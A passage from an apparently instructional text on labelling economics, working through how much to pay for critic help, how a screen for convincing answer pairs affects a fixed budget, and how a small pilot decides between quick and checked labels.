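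The rule also limits how much to spend on help. The hypothetical critic in the discussion of code raised J from 0.4 to 0.5, which makes each label worth (0.5/0.4)² = 1.56 times as much. A buyer who pays $5 per label could therefore spend up to $2.81 more per label on such help, including the rater's time to read it, provided the critic doesn't add a systematic error.

The buyer has to recognise the convincing pairs before anyone has checked them. A pilot may show that they come mostly from certain subjects, or from answers that cite studies. Suppose a screen based on such traits picks out only half of the convincing pairs and also sends 10% of the ordinary ones for checking. The budget then covers 1,163 pairs. Of the 233 convincing ones, about 150 get a right label and 83 a wrong one. This is much worse than with a perfect screen, but far better than with quick labels alone.

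A small pilot can settle the choice. At these prices, checked labels are the better buy for convincing pairs if quick labels are right less than about 66% of the time. If quick raters get 44% right on 20 such pairs with reference verdicts, the margin of error is 22 points. Their accuracy could then be above 50%, so the pilot wouldn't show that they do worse than a coin toss, but the top of the range is about 66%, which is just low enough to justify paying for the checks.
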